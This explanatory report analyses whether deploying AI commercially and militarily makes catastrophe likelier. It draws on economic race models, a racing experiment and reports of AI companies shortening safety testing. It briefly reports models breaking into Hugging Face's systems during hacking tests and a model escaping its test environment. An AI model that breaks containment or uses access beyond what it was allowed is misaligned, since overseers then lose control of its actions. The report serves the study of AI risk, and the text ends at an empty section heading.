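# Whether the Commercial and Military Deployment of AI Makes AI-Driven Catastrophe Less Likely or More Likely

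## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Companies sell artificial intelligence (AI) to the public and to other businesses. Armed forces use it for jobs ranging from paperwork to choosing targets, and the companies that build AI systems use them to help build the next ones. Researchers, executives and officials disagree about how this use affects the chance of a catastrophe in which AI is a main cause. The disagreement matters for decisions such as whether to release a model now or next year, or whether to ask for a limit that binds every developer at once.

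People who think deployment makes catastrophe more likely start with competition. They argue that sales and military advantage go mostly to whoever is ahead, so each company or state moves faster than it would if it could count on the others to wait. Testing is easy to cut because it takes time and earns nothing directly. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call competitive pressure a "risk amplifier", meaning a condition that makes every kind of harm more likely because it pushes systems into use before anyone has tested them enough. Many AI safety researchers and some economists hold some version of this view, and some companies that sell AI hold part of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development of the most capable models, The Decoder reported.

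People on the other side argue that experience with AI makes it safer. A system that millions of people use every day shows its faults early, while it is still too weak for them to do much harm. Buyers drop products that fail, and institutions that have worked with AI for years are less likely to be caught unprepared. Some developers give these reasons for releasing models in steps, a practice they call iterative deployment. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest general statement of the argument in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they describe AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They argue that nobody will let a system make consequential decisions until it has worked reliably where less was at stake, and that a system that badly misreads its instructions would fail long before then.

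Narayanan and Kapoor write that the risks of AI, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment, not development. They are still optimistic because a firm or a regulator can stop a bad system at many points on the way to adoption. They leave military AI out of their analysis, so applying their conclusion to armies requires a further argument.

Defence officials tend to reject a slowdown for a different reason. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for one by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". This claim is about the danger of stopping while rivals continue, so a person could accept it and still believe that military use makes AI more dangerous overall.

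### Public, military and internal deployment

Deployment here means putting an AI system to real use, whoever the user is. Public and commercial deployment has by far the most users. OpenAI told reporters in early December 2026 that its chatbot ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying users (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, 2026, citing Bloomberg).

Military deployment has grown quickly. At the start of the second Trump administration, about 80,000 people in the US defence department used generative AI. By September 2026, according to a senior official cited in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026), 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its portal to commercial models, and about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day. Graham reported a conflicting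 count the same week, of over two million users in seven days, but either figure is a large part of the workforce. Much of this use is office work, which has little to do with starting a war. More than 100,000 personnel also use the Maven Smart System, a command and targeting system that is more directly linked to that risk.

Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model, often comes before a release and sometimes replaces it. It involves few people but may matter a great deal, because a model that leads AI research and development affects how soon its successors arrive and possibly what they are like, even if no customer ever uses it. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

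Commercial and military deployment overlap. The Pentagon's portal runs versions of the same ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that the public uses, and *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how the department opened ChatGPT and Grok to its whole workforce. A company that improves its model for paying customers therefore often improves a military tool too, even if it doesn't intend to.

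### Four kinds of catastrophe

Writers define "catastrophe" differently. Grey and Segerie define it as harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population, with recovery still possible, and reserve "existential" for harm from which humanity never recovers its potential. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider only permanent outcomes. They distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive and may even prosper but can no longer steer their future. This report's working definition covers both recoverable and permanent harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting loss of human control, with AI as a main cause.

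AI could cause such harm in four ways that need separate treatment. In a takeover, AI systems gain power that humans cannot take back, most plausibly because of misalignment, which means that a system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Large-scale misuse does not require misalignment, because the system follows the instructions of someone who wants to release a pathogen or bring down a power grid. In an accident, a model that helps run a critical system such as hospitals, payments or electricity fails without misalignment or malice, and because many institutions rely on the same model, they may all fail together. AI may also start or widen a war, for instance through a false warning that leaves commanders minutes to respond.

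Deployment can raise the danger of one kind of catastrophe while lowering the danger of another. If a developer releases a model that is good at finding software flaws, attackers can use it, which raises the danger of misuse, but defenders can also use it to repair flaws in their own systems before attackers exploit them. Thousands of outsiders may also notice odd behaviour that the developer's testers missed, which could lower the danger of an AI takeover. If the developer keeps the model in-house instead, amateurs cannot misuse it, but far fewer people are looking for signs of misalignment. Neither choice has much effect on the danger of war unless an army uses the model.

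Ordinary failures also provide only part of the evidence needed to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki break a catastrophe into five steps: a dangerous process starts, it has real effects, it spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and efforts to preserve or rebuild what matters fail. Each step needs its own evidence. Records of chatbots misbehaving are useful for estimating how often things start to go wrong, but much less useful for estimating how often such problems would spread past every barrier.

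### The hazard rate

To compare dangers that build up over time, analysts borrow a quantity from the study of survival and machine failure. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economic model of competing AI companies, gives a simple case. Suppose the hazard rate is 1 percent a month and stays there for a year. Adding up the months gives a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12. The probability of a catastrophe at some point in the year is then

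P = 1 − exp(−H) = 1 − exp(−0.12) ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 percent. It falls a little short of 12 because the later months count only if the world has got through the earlier ones. At low levels the two numbers nearly agree, but they come apart as the danger grows. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a probability of 75 percent, and no amount of hazard takes the probability past 100.

Hazard rates for different routes to catastrophe add up, so deployment can reduce the risk from one route and still raise the total. In an invented example, the monthly rates are 0.4 percent for takeover, 0.3 for misuse, 0.1 for accidents and 0.2 for war, which total 1 percent. If wide release halves the takeover rate and doubles the misuse rate, the total rises to 1.1 percent a month, and the probability of catastrophe over a year rises from about 11.3 to 12.4 percent.

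Time matters as much as the rate. A slower path that cuts the hazard to 0.4 percent a month but takes two years gives a cumulative hazard of 0.096 and a probability of catastrophe of about 9 percent, which is lower than for one year at 1 percent a month. If the slower path only cuts the rate to 0.6 percent, the probability over the two years is about 13 percent, which is higher than for the one-year path.

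### How deployment can change the hazard

Gan splits the hazard in a way that shows where some of the effects enter. Having a model of a given capability in use carries a danger that accrues every month, which Gan calls state hazard. Training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows carries another, step hazard, which accrues with each gain in capability. Knowledge about safety shrinks both. In symbols,

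hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × exp(−S),

where F is the capability of the most advanced model, h(F) is the state hazard at that level, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, speed is the rate at which F rises, and S is the stock of safety knowledge.

Deployment can speed up or slow down AI development. Revenue pays for chips and research, and the prospect of a market gives companies a reason to reach it first, but chips used to serve customers are not available for training. How far one effect offsets the other is a financial question that cannot be answered from the formula.

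It can also affect S. With the values Gan picks to match a scenario, a year of safety research at the normal rate multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by about 0.36. Slowing down gives that knowledge time to build up, but it also exposes people to each dangerous model for longer. If safety research produced no knowledge in Gan's model, slowing down would only add exposure, and nobody would gain from it. People who favour deployment say that developers learn about safety from use itself. Gan's equations don't include this effect. In them, the stock of knowledge grows with time and with the computing power that companies give to safety research, not with the number of customers. The model is therefore useful for stating this dispute but poorly suited to settling it.

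Access is the third channel, and the formula has no separate term for it. A chatbot that can only write text has fewer ways to do damage than an agent, a system that carries out tasks through software on its own. Sienicki and Sienicki list access among the conditions for a catastrophe that an AI system brings about by itself, along with capability, autonomy, the ability to persist, strategic skill and weak safeguards. Deploying a system largely means granting it access. The US Department of War says its staff deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in the portal's first six months, and Harper reported the department's plans to put frontier models on secret and top-secret networks. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that organisations extend access only as systems earn it. Whether deployment makes catastrophe more or less likely depends partly on whether organisations still do this under pressure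 from a close rival.

Deployment also affects society's defences. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main protection against misuse lies outside the model, in measures such as filtering email, fixing software flaws and screening orders for biological materials. AI can strengthen all of these, but only if defenders have it. Releasing AI to defenders also gives attackers access, so the effect depends on who uses it sooner. That may differ between software, where a fix can go out in hours, and biology, where a vaccine takes much longer.

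Finally, deployment affects legislation. Visible harm can prompt legislators to act when they would have ignored a warning about a laboratory model. But a profitable industry with a billion users can resist regulation, and a government that depends on AI for its defence may not want it. This channel is the hardest to quantify because it works slowly and through politics.

### Why private choices may not match the public interest

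An external cost is the part of a harm that falls on people other than those who caused it. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn $2 billion by releasing a model three months early, and that doing so adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe costing the world $100 trillion. The most the company can lose is its own value, so it puts its expected loss at $1 billion and goes ahead, even if nobody there is reckless or mistaken about the odds. The expected loss to the world as a whole is $100 billion.

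Gan applies the idea to companies that share one danger. With three equal companies, each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds but keeps the full benefit of arriving sooner. Gan calls this the hazard externality. A rule that the companies agreed on among themselves would remove it, but would still not be the best rule for everybody, because it would ignore both harm to people with no stake in the companies and gains to customers. Deployment also has external benefits, such as cheaper medicine or a safety lesson that a competitor learns for free, and a company that ignores them may release too little.

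Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies race to the bottom on safety when they can pass the costs to others, and cite steamboats, mines and meatpacking as examples. They expect regulation to make AI companies bear these costs, as it did in those industries. This is reasonable for harms that people can trace and that happen often enough to learn from. But a catastrophe may be untraceable and too rare to learn from, and no court can make a company pay in full for a loss many times larger than its assets.

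### Compared with what

To say whether deployment makes catastrophe more likely, one must first specify what would happen otherwise. A world without AI is not a realistic alternative, and the alternatives that are realistic differ a good deal from one another.

One option is to release the same models more slowly, after more months of testing. This delays public access and gives safety researchers time, but if the developer keeps training at full speed, the gap between its newest models and those outsiders have seen widens. Another option is to use models only internally. This sharply reduces misuse by outsiders, unless someone steals the model, but it also sharply reduces what the developer learns from customers. The model may still write code and run experiments for its successor, so internal use is a narrower kind of deployment. It would also cut off revenue, and the effect on the speed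 of development would depend on whether investors keep paying.

A common limit on all developers can slow training itself, and no developer falls behind its rivals by obeying it. But it requires checking that everyone complies, which for military systems means checks between states that do not trust each other. Gan's calculations suggest that when one company holds back alone, its rivals slow down less than it does, and the industry gains much less safety than it would if the same restraint applied to every company.

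Many opposing arguments about deployment address different questions. The Pentagon official's remark about unilateral disarmament is an objection to slowing down alone, not to a common limit. The case for a common limit does not show that one company would make the world safer by withdrawing its product while the others carried on.

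## How a race makes developers go faster than they would jointly choose

Several economists and philosophers have built formal models of competition between AI developers, mostly to learn when companies that all fear a disaster would still rush development. In each model, a developer picks a speed or a level of caution, whoever gets ahead earns more than the others, and a disaster hurts everybody. The researchers assume the danger of AI rather than measure it, then work out how self-interested developers would respond.

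### Giving up safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out an early model of this kind. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

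A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For companies, e would be high if the winner took the whole market and lower if the runner-up could still earn a good profit.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

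s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

In this model, teams cut safety when μ, the importance of capability relative to safety, is smaller than en, the enmity between teams multiplied by the number of teams. Otherwise, every team chooses complete safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams produce a 50 percent risk and five teams an 80 percent risk. Extra rivals make each team less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous, while cutting safety still improves its chances by the same amount. With two teams, halving enmity removes the risk.

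Knowing more about the competition raises the risk in most cases. For two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give no risk if the teams know nothing, 33 percent if each knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take a chance on cutting safety. When all capabilities are public, the leader knows its lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team would have to cut its own to s − Δ to overtake, and it prefers to let the leader win if s(1 − e) is at least as large. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake, and this limit is near zero when the race is close.

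Both results have exceptions. When capability and enmity both matter little, full information can be safer than private information. Adding teams can also lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and gains little by cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

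Each team in this model chooses once, and nobody learns anything by waiting. Estimating how much a race speeds up development requires a model that includes time.

### What a month of delay is worth

Gan models N companies that start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls the time between these two stages the takeoff period. Each company devotes a fixed share of its computing power, which it chooses, to capability research and 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. More capability research shortens the takeoff period. A catastrophe, by which Gan means misalignment leading to a disaster or loss of control, wipes out every company's future earnings, no matter whose model caused it.

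If there is no catastrophe, each company keeps a business worth B and one of them also wins a prize worth Π. Four more symbols are needed:

- π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake, Π/(Π + NB).
- κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by exp(κ).
- r is the discount rate, the proportion by which a reward loses value to the company for each month it has to wait.
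- V is the safety value of a month, meaning the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes when every company takes it. A V of 1 percent means that the month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01.

The value of a month's delay, V, depends on how fast the companies are going. In a fast race, the delay is worth a lot because the extra safety knowledge protects against a large danger still to come. After years of slow progress, little of that danger remains, so another month of delay adds little protection.

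Now suppose the companies are level and one of them considers arriving a month sooner. Its own systems carry 1/N of the industry's hazard, so its haste adds V/N to the danger that everyone shares. In return it collects its reward a month earlier, a gain of r. It also becomes likelier to win the prize. Its chance was 1/N, and the head start raises that by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). As a proportion of everything the company expects to earn, this is worth κ(N − 1)π/N. The company keeps speeding up until the cost and the gains are equal:

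V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition for a race:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A common rule that sets one speed for all the companies changes both sides of the calculation. The industry counts the whole of V, since all the systems move together. The prize drops out because some company wins it at any speed. Only discounting still favours haste, so the companies would jointly stop speeding up at

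V = r.

Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. This makes Nr 0.75 percent and κ(N − 1)π 7.5 percent, which add up to about 8.3 percent. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the month would remove at least that much hazard, whereas a common rule would accept it for 0.25 percent. Most of the difference comes from the contest. The contest isn't especially fierce, since a company a full year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize only 55 percent of the time.

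| Arrangement among three companies | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The companies in the bottom row put almost 95 percent of their computing power into serving customers, compared with 45 percent in the race. They slow down by selling existing AI systems for longer and releasing new ones later. The harm from competition in this model therefore comes from the pace of research, not from the number of people using AI.

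### How much the numbers depend on the assumptions

Gan assumed the figures in the top row of the table. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. The model's contribution is the comparison with the other rows, which changes with the inputs. If the contest is half as sensitive to arrival dates, the race takes 29 months and the risk is 49 percent. If it is twice as sensitive, companies put as much computing power as they can into research and the risk is 81 percent.

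How much of the added risk comes from the prize for speed depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each company must first count all the hazard that its own research adds, research falls to 3.1 percent of computing power and the risk falls to 33 percent, which leaves only 39 percent of the gap due to the prize. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the harm it does will accept three times as much harm for the same chance at the prize. Averaging over both orders attributes about 65 percent of the gap to the prize.

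If a full-speed race carries only a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, the common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent, but the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44 percent. Below about 12 percent, Gan's method for fitting the contest stops working, because companies would put more than half their computing power into research even with no prize for speed. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed race. If the risk from such a race is that low, companies' indifference to shared harm is enough to explain why they would go fast.

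The payoff leaves out income from customers during the takeoff period. With that income included, a company might keep more computing power for customers, or rush to release a model they would pay more for. Safety knowledge doesn't grow with use in Gan's equations. If it did, the slow path might be safer than it appears in the table, because it has many customers. If developers mostly learn from problems that appear only in new models, they would learn less from waiting than Gan assumes.

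Requiring safety research also lowers risk much less when companies are racing. In Gan's model, when every company must put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, racing companies raise capability research to 75 percent, the most the requirement allows. The risk falls from 75 percent to about 54 percent. When the same requirement is combined with a common rule on speed, the risk is about 4 percent. Gan therefore expects voluntary safety audits, such as those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, to lower risk somewhat without slowing the race.

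### More competitors, or one that holds back

In the main version of Gan's model, adding a company makes all of them race harder. With two companies, each accepts a month of delay only if it removes at least 5 percent of the hazard. That threshold rises to 8.3 percent with three companies and 10.6 percent with four, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. These figures isolate the effect on incentives by assuming that an extra company doesn't change the industry's hazard at any given speed. If every company instead brings its own fixed amount of hazard, each may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one company up to five.

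*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. In the model, when the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. This result is awkward for competition policy, which usually treats more rivals as good for customers.

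Cutting the AI industry's resources would not necessarily make it safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but that the effect on risk changes direction at a critical market size. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because a firm that isn't desperate to move fast can pursue both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce risk in a market with many firms but increase it in a market with few.

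The two models differ more on what happens if one company slows down alone. In the UChicago Harris account, a company that can convincingly commit to a slower, safer path leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Gan finds a weaker response. When one of three companies cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 percent to 35, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the same cut would achieve if it bound all three companies. If one company slows only slightly, its rivals also slow when the prize is large compared with the business each company keeps anyway, but speed up when it is small. Gan's baseline is exactly on the line between the two. A company that wants to lead by example can't know from theory alone how its rivals will respond.

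### If every discovery were public at once

Gan also considers the case where every company immediately publishes all its findings about capability. All of them would then build on one shared frontier. A company that did more research would make every company arrive sooner, so it could never get ahead and speed would no longer help it win the prize. Its research would also raise the hazard of every company's systems. With N companies contributing equally to the frontier, each one's effort changes the shared hazard and timetable in the same proportion, 1/N. The 1/N cancels, leaving V = r, the same condition as under a common rule, without anyone having to enforce a speed limit.

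Gan calls this open source in its ideal form, and real open releases fall far short of it. A company that publishes after six months keeps a six-month lead, so part of the race returns. A company that keeps some research private also has a reason to hurry again. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who can read the findings too. It also counts only harm from misalignment, not deliberate harm by people using published methods. The result is better as an explanation of why secrecy feeds a race than as a case for publishing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

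### Whether greater danger stops a race

A natural hope is that companies will slow down by themselves once the danger is large enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, argues that they won't. Two players are close to deploying AGI. Write W for the value of the prize, q for the probability that the AI is safe, D for what a disaster would cost each player, and I for the cost of the investment. If the winner takes everything, the player that deploys first expects

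qW − (1 − q)D − I,

and the player that waits expects −(1 − q)D, because the disaster reaches it as well. The difference is qW − I. D has vanished, so the size of the disaster has no bearing on whether to go first.

Deploying is worthwhile in its own right only if the whole first expression is positive, which depends partly on D. Suppose q = 0.8, I = 1 and D = 100. Each player will try to go first once the prize is worth more than 1.25, but expects to come out ahead only if it is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the upper limit to 51.25 and leaves the lower one unchanged. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that when the market is larger than a critical size, firms race even though they expect to lose by it. Dziuda's explanation, in the UChicago Harris account, is that a firm will suffer from a catastrophe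 whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

In Tan's model, worry about the danger can even make players go faster. A player that believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's has an extra incentive to go first, equal to D times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If it puts these at 85 and 75 percent and D is 100, the extra incentive is worth 10, several times what it needs to cover its investment. If each player believes its own AI would be safer, both hurry.

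Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about high risk. In their model, two firms each continuously choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a full race). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions, rises at a steady rate g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, the hazard grows or stays level as the gap widens. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a lower rate, β, as its rival's capability rises.

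Suppose both firms start at the threshold. If they race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard from racing is lower than this, racing is better even for the two firms jointly, and they race. A firm that slows to the pace of safety while the other races gives up growth of (1 − g)α. When the hazard is higher than that, a firm does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so a permanent race can't be an equilibrium. Between the two values, either a race or restraint can last, depending on which the firms expect. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at g = 0.9, they drop to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms then give up little growth by keeping pace with safety.

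Even in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, high risk doesn't always make the leader slow down. If safety has already fallen far behind, the leader races forever, because waiting would mean losing growth for a long time while the danger remained.

These models reach different conclusions about high risk mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what holding back achieves. Tan compares going first with going second on a given date, so a player who holds back changes neither when the AI arrives nor the chance of disaster. More time for safety research does make AI safer in Tan's equations, but the comparison excludes the option of both players taking that time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends on the most capable system in existence, so the leader can lower the danger by stopping. Their assumption fits a company with a clear lead, while Tan's fits several evenly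 matched companies, each certain that another is about to deploy.

Gan's figures also suggest that the companies' speed depends more on how much danger a delay would remove than on how much danger there is. When Gan makes safety research a quarter less productive, the risk at the original speed rises from 75 to 86 percent. The companies respond by racing harder, up to the 95 percent limit, because a month of delay now removes too little danger to be worth it to them.

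Tan offers another way to reconcile the results. A 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon finds that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that this describes players who haven't started racing, whereas players already in a race each assume the other will accelerate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this last point for states, arguing that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so a state can't treat it as the best choice regardless of what the opponent does.

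### Hidden models

Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a company uses a new model internally for a fixed time before release, and rivals learn of it only at release. A company that breaks an understanding to go slowly can then build a lead before rivals react, and a longer delay allows a larger lead. At intermediate levels of danger, companies keep to the understanding only if the delay is short enough. Prompt release therefore has a benefit beyond serving customers, because it lets competitors see each other's progress. However, this version of their theoretical model leaves out the risks of in-house use, since it assumes that a system creates danger only once it is public.

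This seems to clash with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another. The results differ because the teams can do different things with the information. Armstrong's teams choose once, so a team that learns of a close rival can only cut its safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms meet repeatedly, so each can hold back as long as it can see the other doing the same. Real developers can adjust from month to month, so the later model fits them better. The older result probably still applies to a final sprint, when there is no time left to respond.

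### People playing a race for small stakes

All these models assume that developers calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. The main analysis covers 338 participants recruited online, who played in pairs, each acting as a company. In every round, players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more in that round. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further one.

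Whoever had gone furthest at the end won 100 points, far more than anyone was likely to collect from the rounds. But the winner could then lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent in the three groups.

The results didn't support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and the risks they took in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. That difference is about a third of the standard deviation among individuals, which is modest for such a large change in risk. The researchers calculate that at 90 percent, the best of four simple strategies was to start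 with Safe and then copy the rival, but many participants evidently didn't do this.

In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if a rival had chosen it in the previous round, controlling for the participant's own last choice and position. When the researchers used the type of analysis they had preregistered, the estimate was smaller and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

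The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. In the fullest analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. For people who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was in the opposite direction. The result was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded each person's first move. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these links between rounds as cause and effect.

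Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn a bonus of up to £5, with £2 for winning the race. A game like this can show that people tend to match a competitor's risky move even when doing so endangers their own winnings, and can cast doubt on the idea that only reckless people race. But we can't infer from it how strong the tendency would be in a company with billions of dollars at stake, where boards, lawyers and safety staff all influence decisions. Larger stakes might make people more careful or more afraid of losing, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

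The design also has two flaws that larger prizes wouldn't fix. Every participant had a rival, so without a group playing alone for comparison, the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play came from competition. And a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the formal models depend on harm that falls on everybody. A version in which one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings would come much closer to testing those models.

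## What AI companies have done to safety work under competition

The race models predict that companies will be less cautious than they would jointly choose to be, not that they will drop caution altogether. The models are therefore consistent with a company pausing training, and a company shortening its testing isn't enough to confirm them. A company doing less than it thinks every company should do, and giving its rivals as the reason, is better evidence. There have been some cases of this since 2024, along with several expensive delays.

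### Less time for testing

In July 2024, Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski reported in the Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. Employees told them that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned that year. Leike said publicly that safety had lost out to product pressure, which OpenAI disputed (Voss, 2026, *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*).

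In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, which was released in 2023. Criddle's sources blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

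That answer could be partly right. A program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, which might take specialists weeks. But automation mostly speeds up tests that are already designed, and people find unexpected abilities by trying things out, which is harder to speed up. The staff accounts are good evidence that testing periods got shorter and that insiders thought competition was the cause. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI found fewer faults, because nobody outside the company can compare the results of the short and long tests.

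More testing isn't always safer, either. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found three in which a model had got out of its test environment, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. Testing a model that can attack other computers is risky if the company hasn't isolated the test environment, and a count of testing hours doesn't measure that risk.

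### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Several frontier developers publish policies that tie the precautions they will take to what a model can do. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. These policies are meant to settle the rules before a model is finished and a launch date is close. Both companies have since made some of their rules depend on what competitors do.

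Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also commits to keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's stated reason is that such a release would raise the baseline level of danger and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve.

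The argument is fairly strong for misuse, because OpenAI protects few people by refusing help that a criminal can get from a competitor's model. It is much weaker for misalignment, since a second poorly controlled system adds its own danger whatever the first one does. The requirement to announce any adjustment is useful because outsiders should then be able to tell when OpenAI has used the clause.

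Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it weakened its 2023 promise not to train models above certain capability levels unless it already had adequate protections for them. It now separates the precautions it will take by itself from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it publishes safety goals and regular risk reports. It told Time that it would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

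Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Voss, Kaplan also cited the need for flexibility to remain viable. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, but Kaplan's explanation was about competition between companies. The policy also includes the argument that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

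This is close to Tan's assumption that one player achieves nothing by holding back. Anthropic's remaining promise is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, since it applies only when the company is in the lead. But rivals can't easily rely on the promise, because Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead and whether the risk is significant. Anthropic therefore gave up much of its ability to make the convincing commitments that slow rivals in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

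A weaker policy doesn't prove that Anthropic became less careful in practice. Nine months after the revision, the company delayed a major training run, though no rule clearly required it to.

### Releases that Anthropic held back

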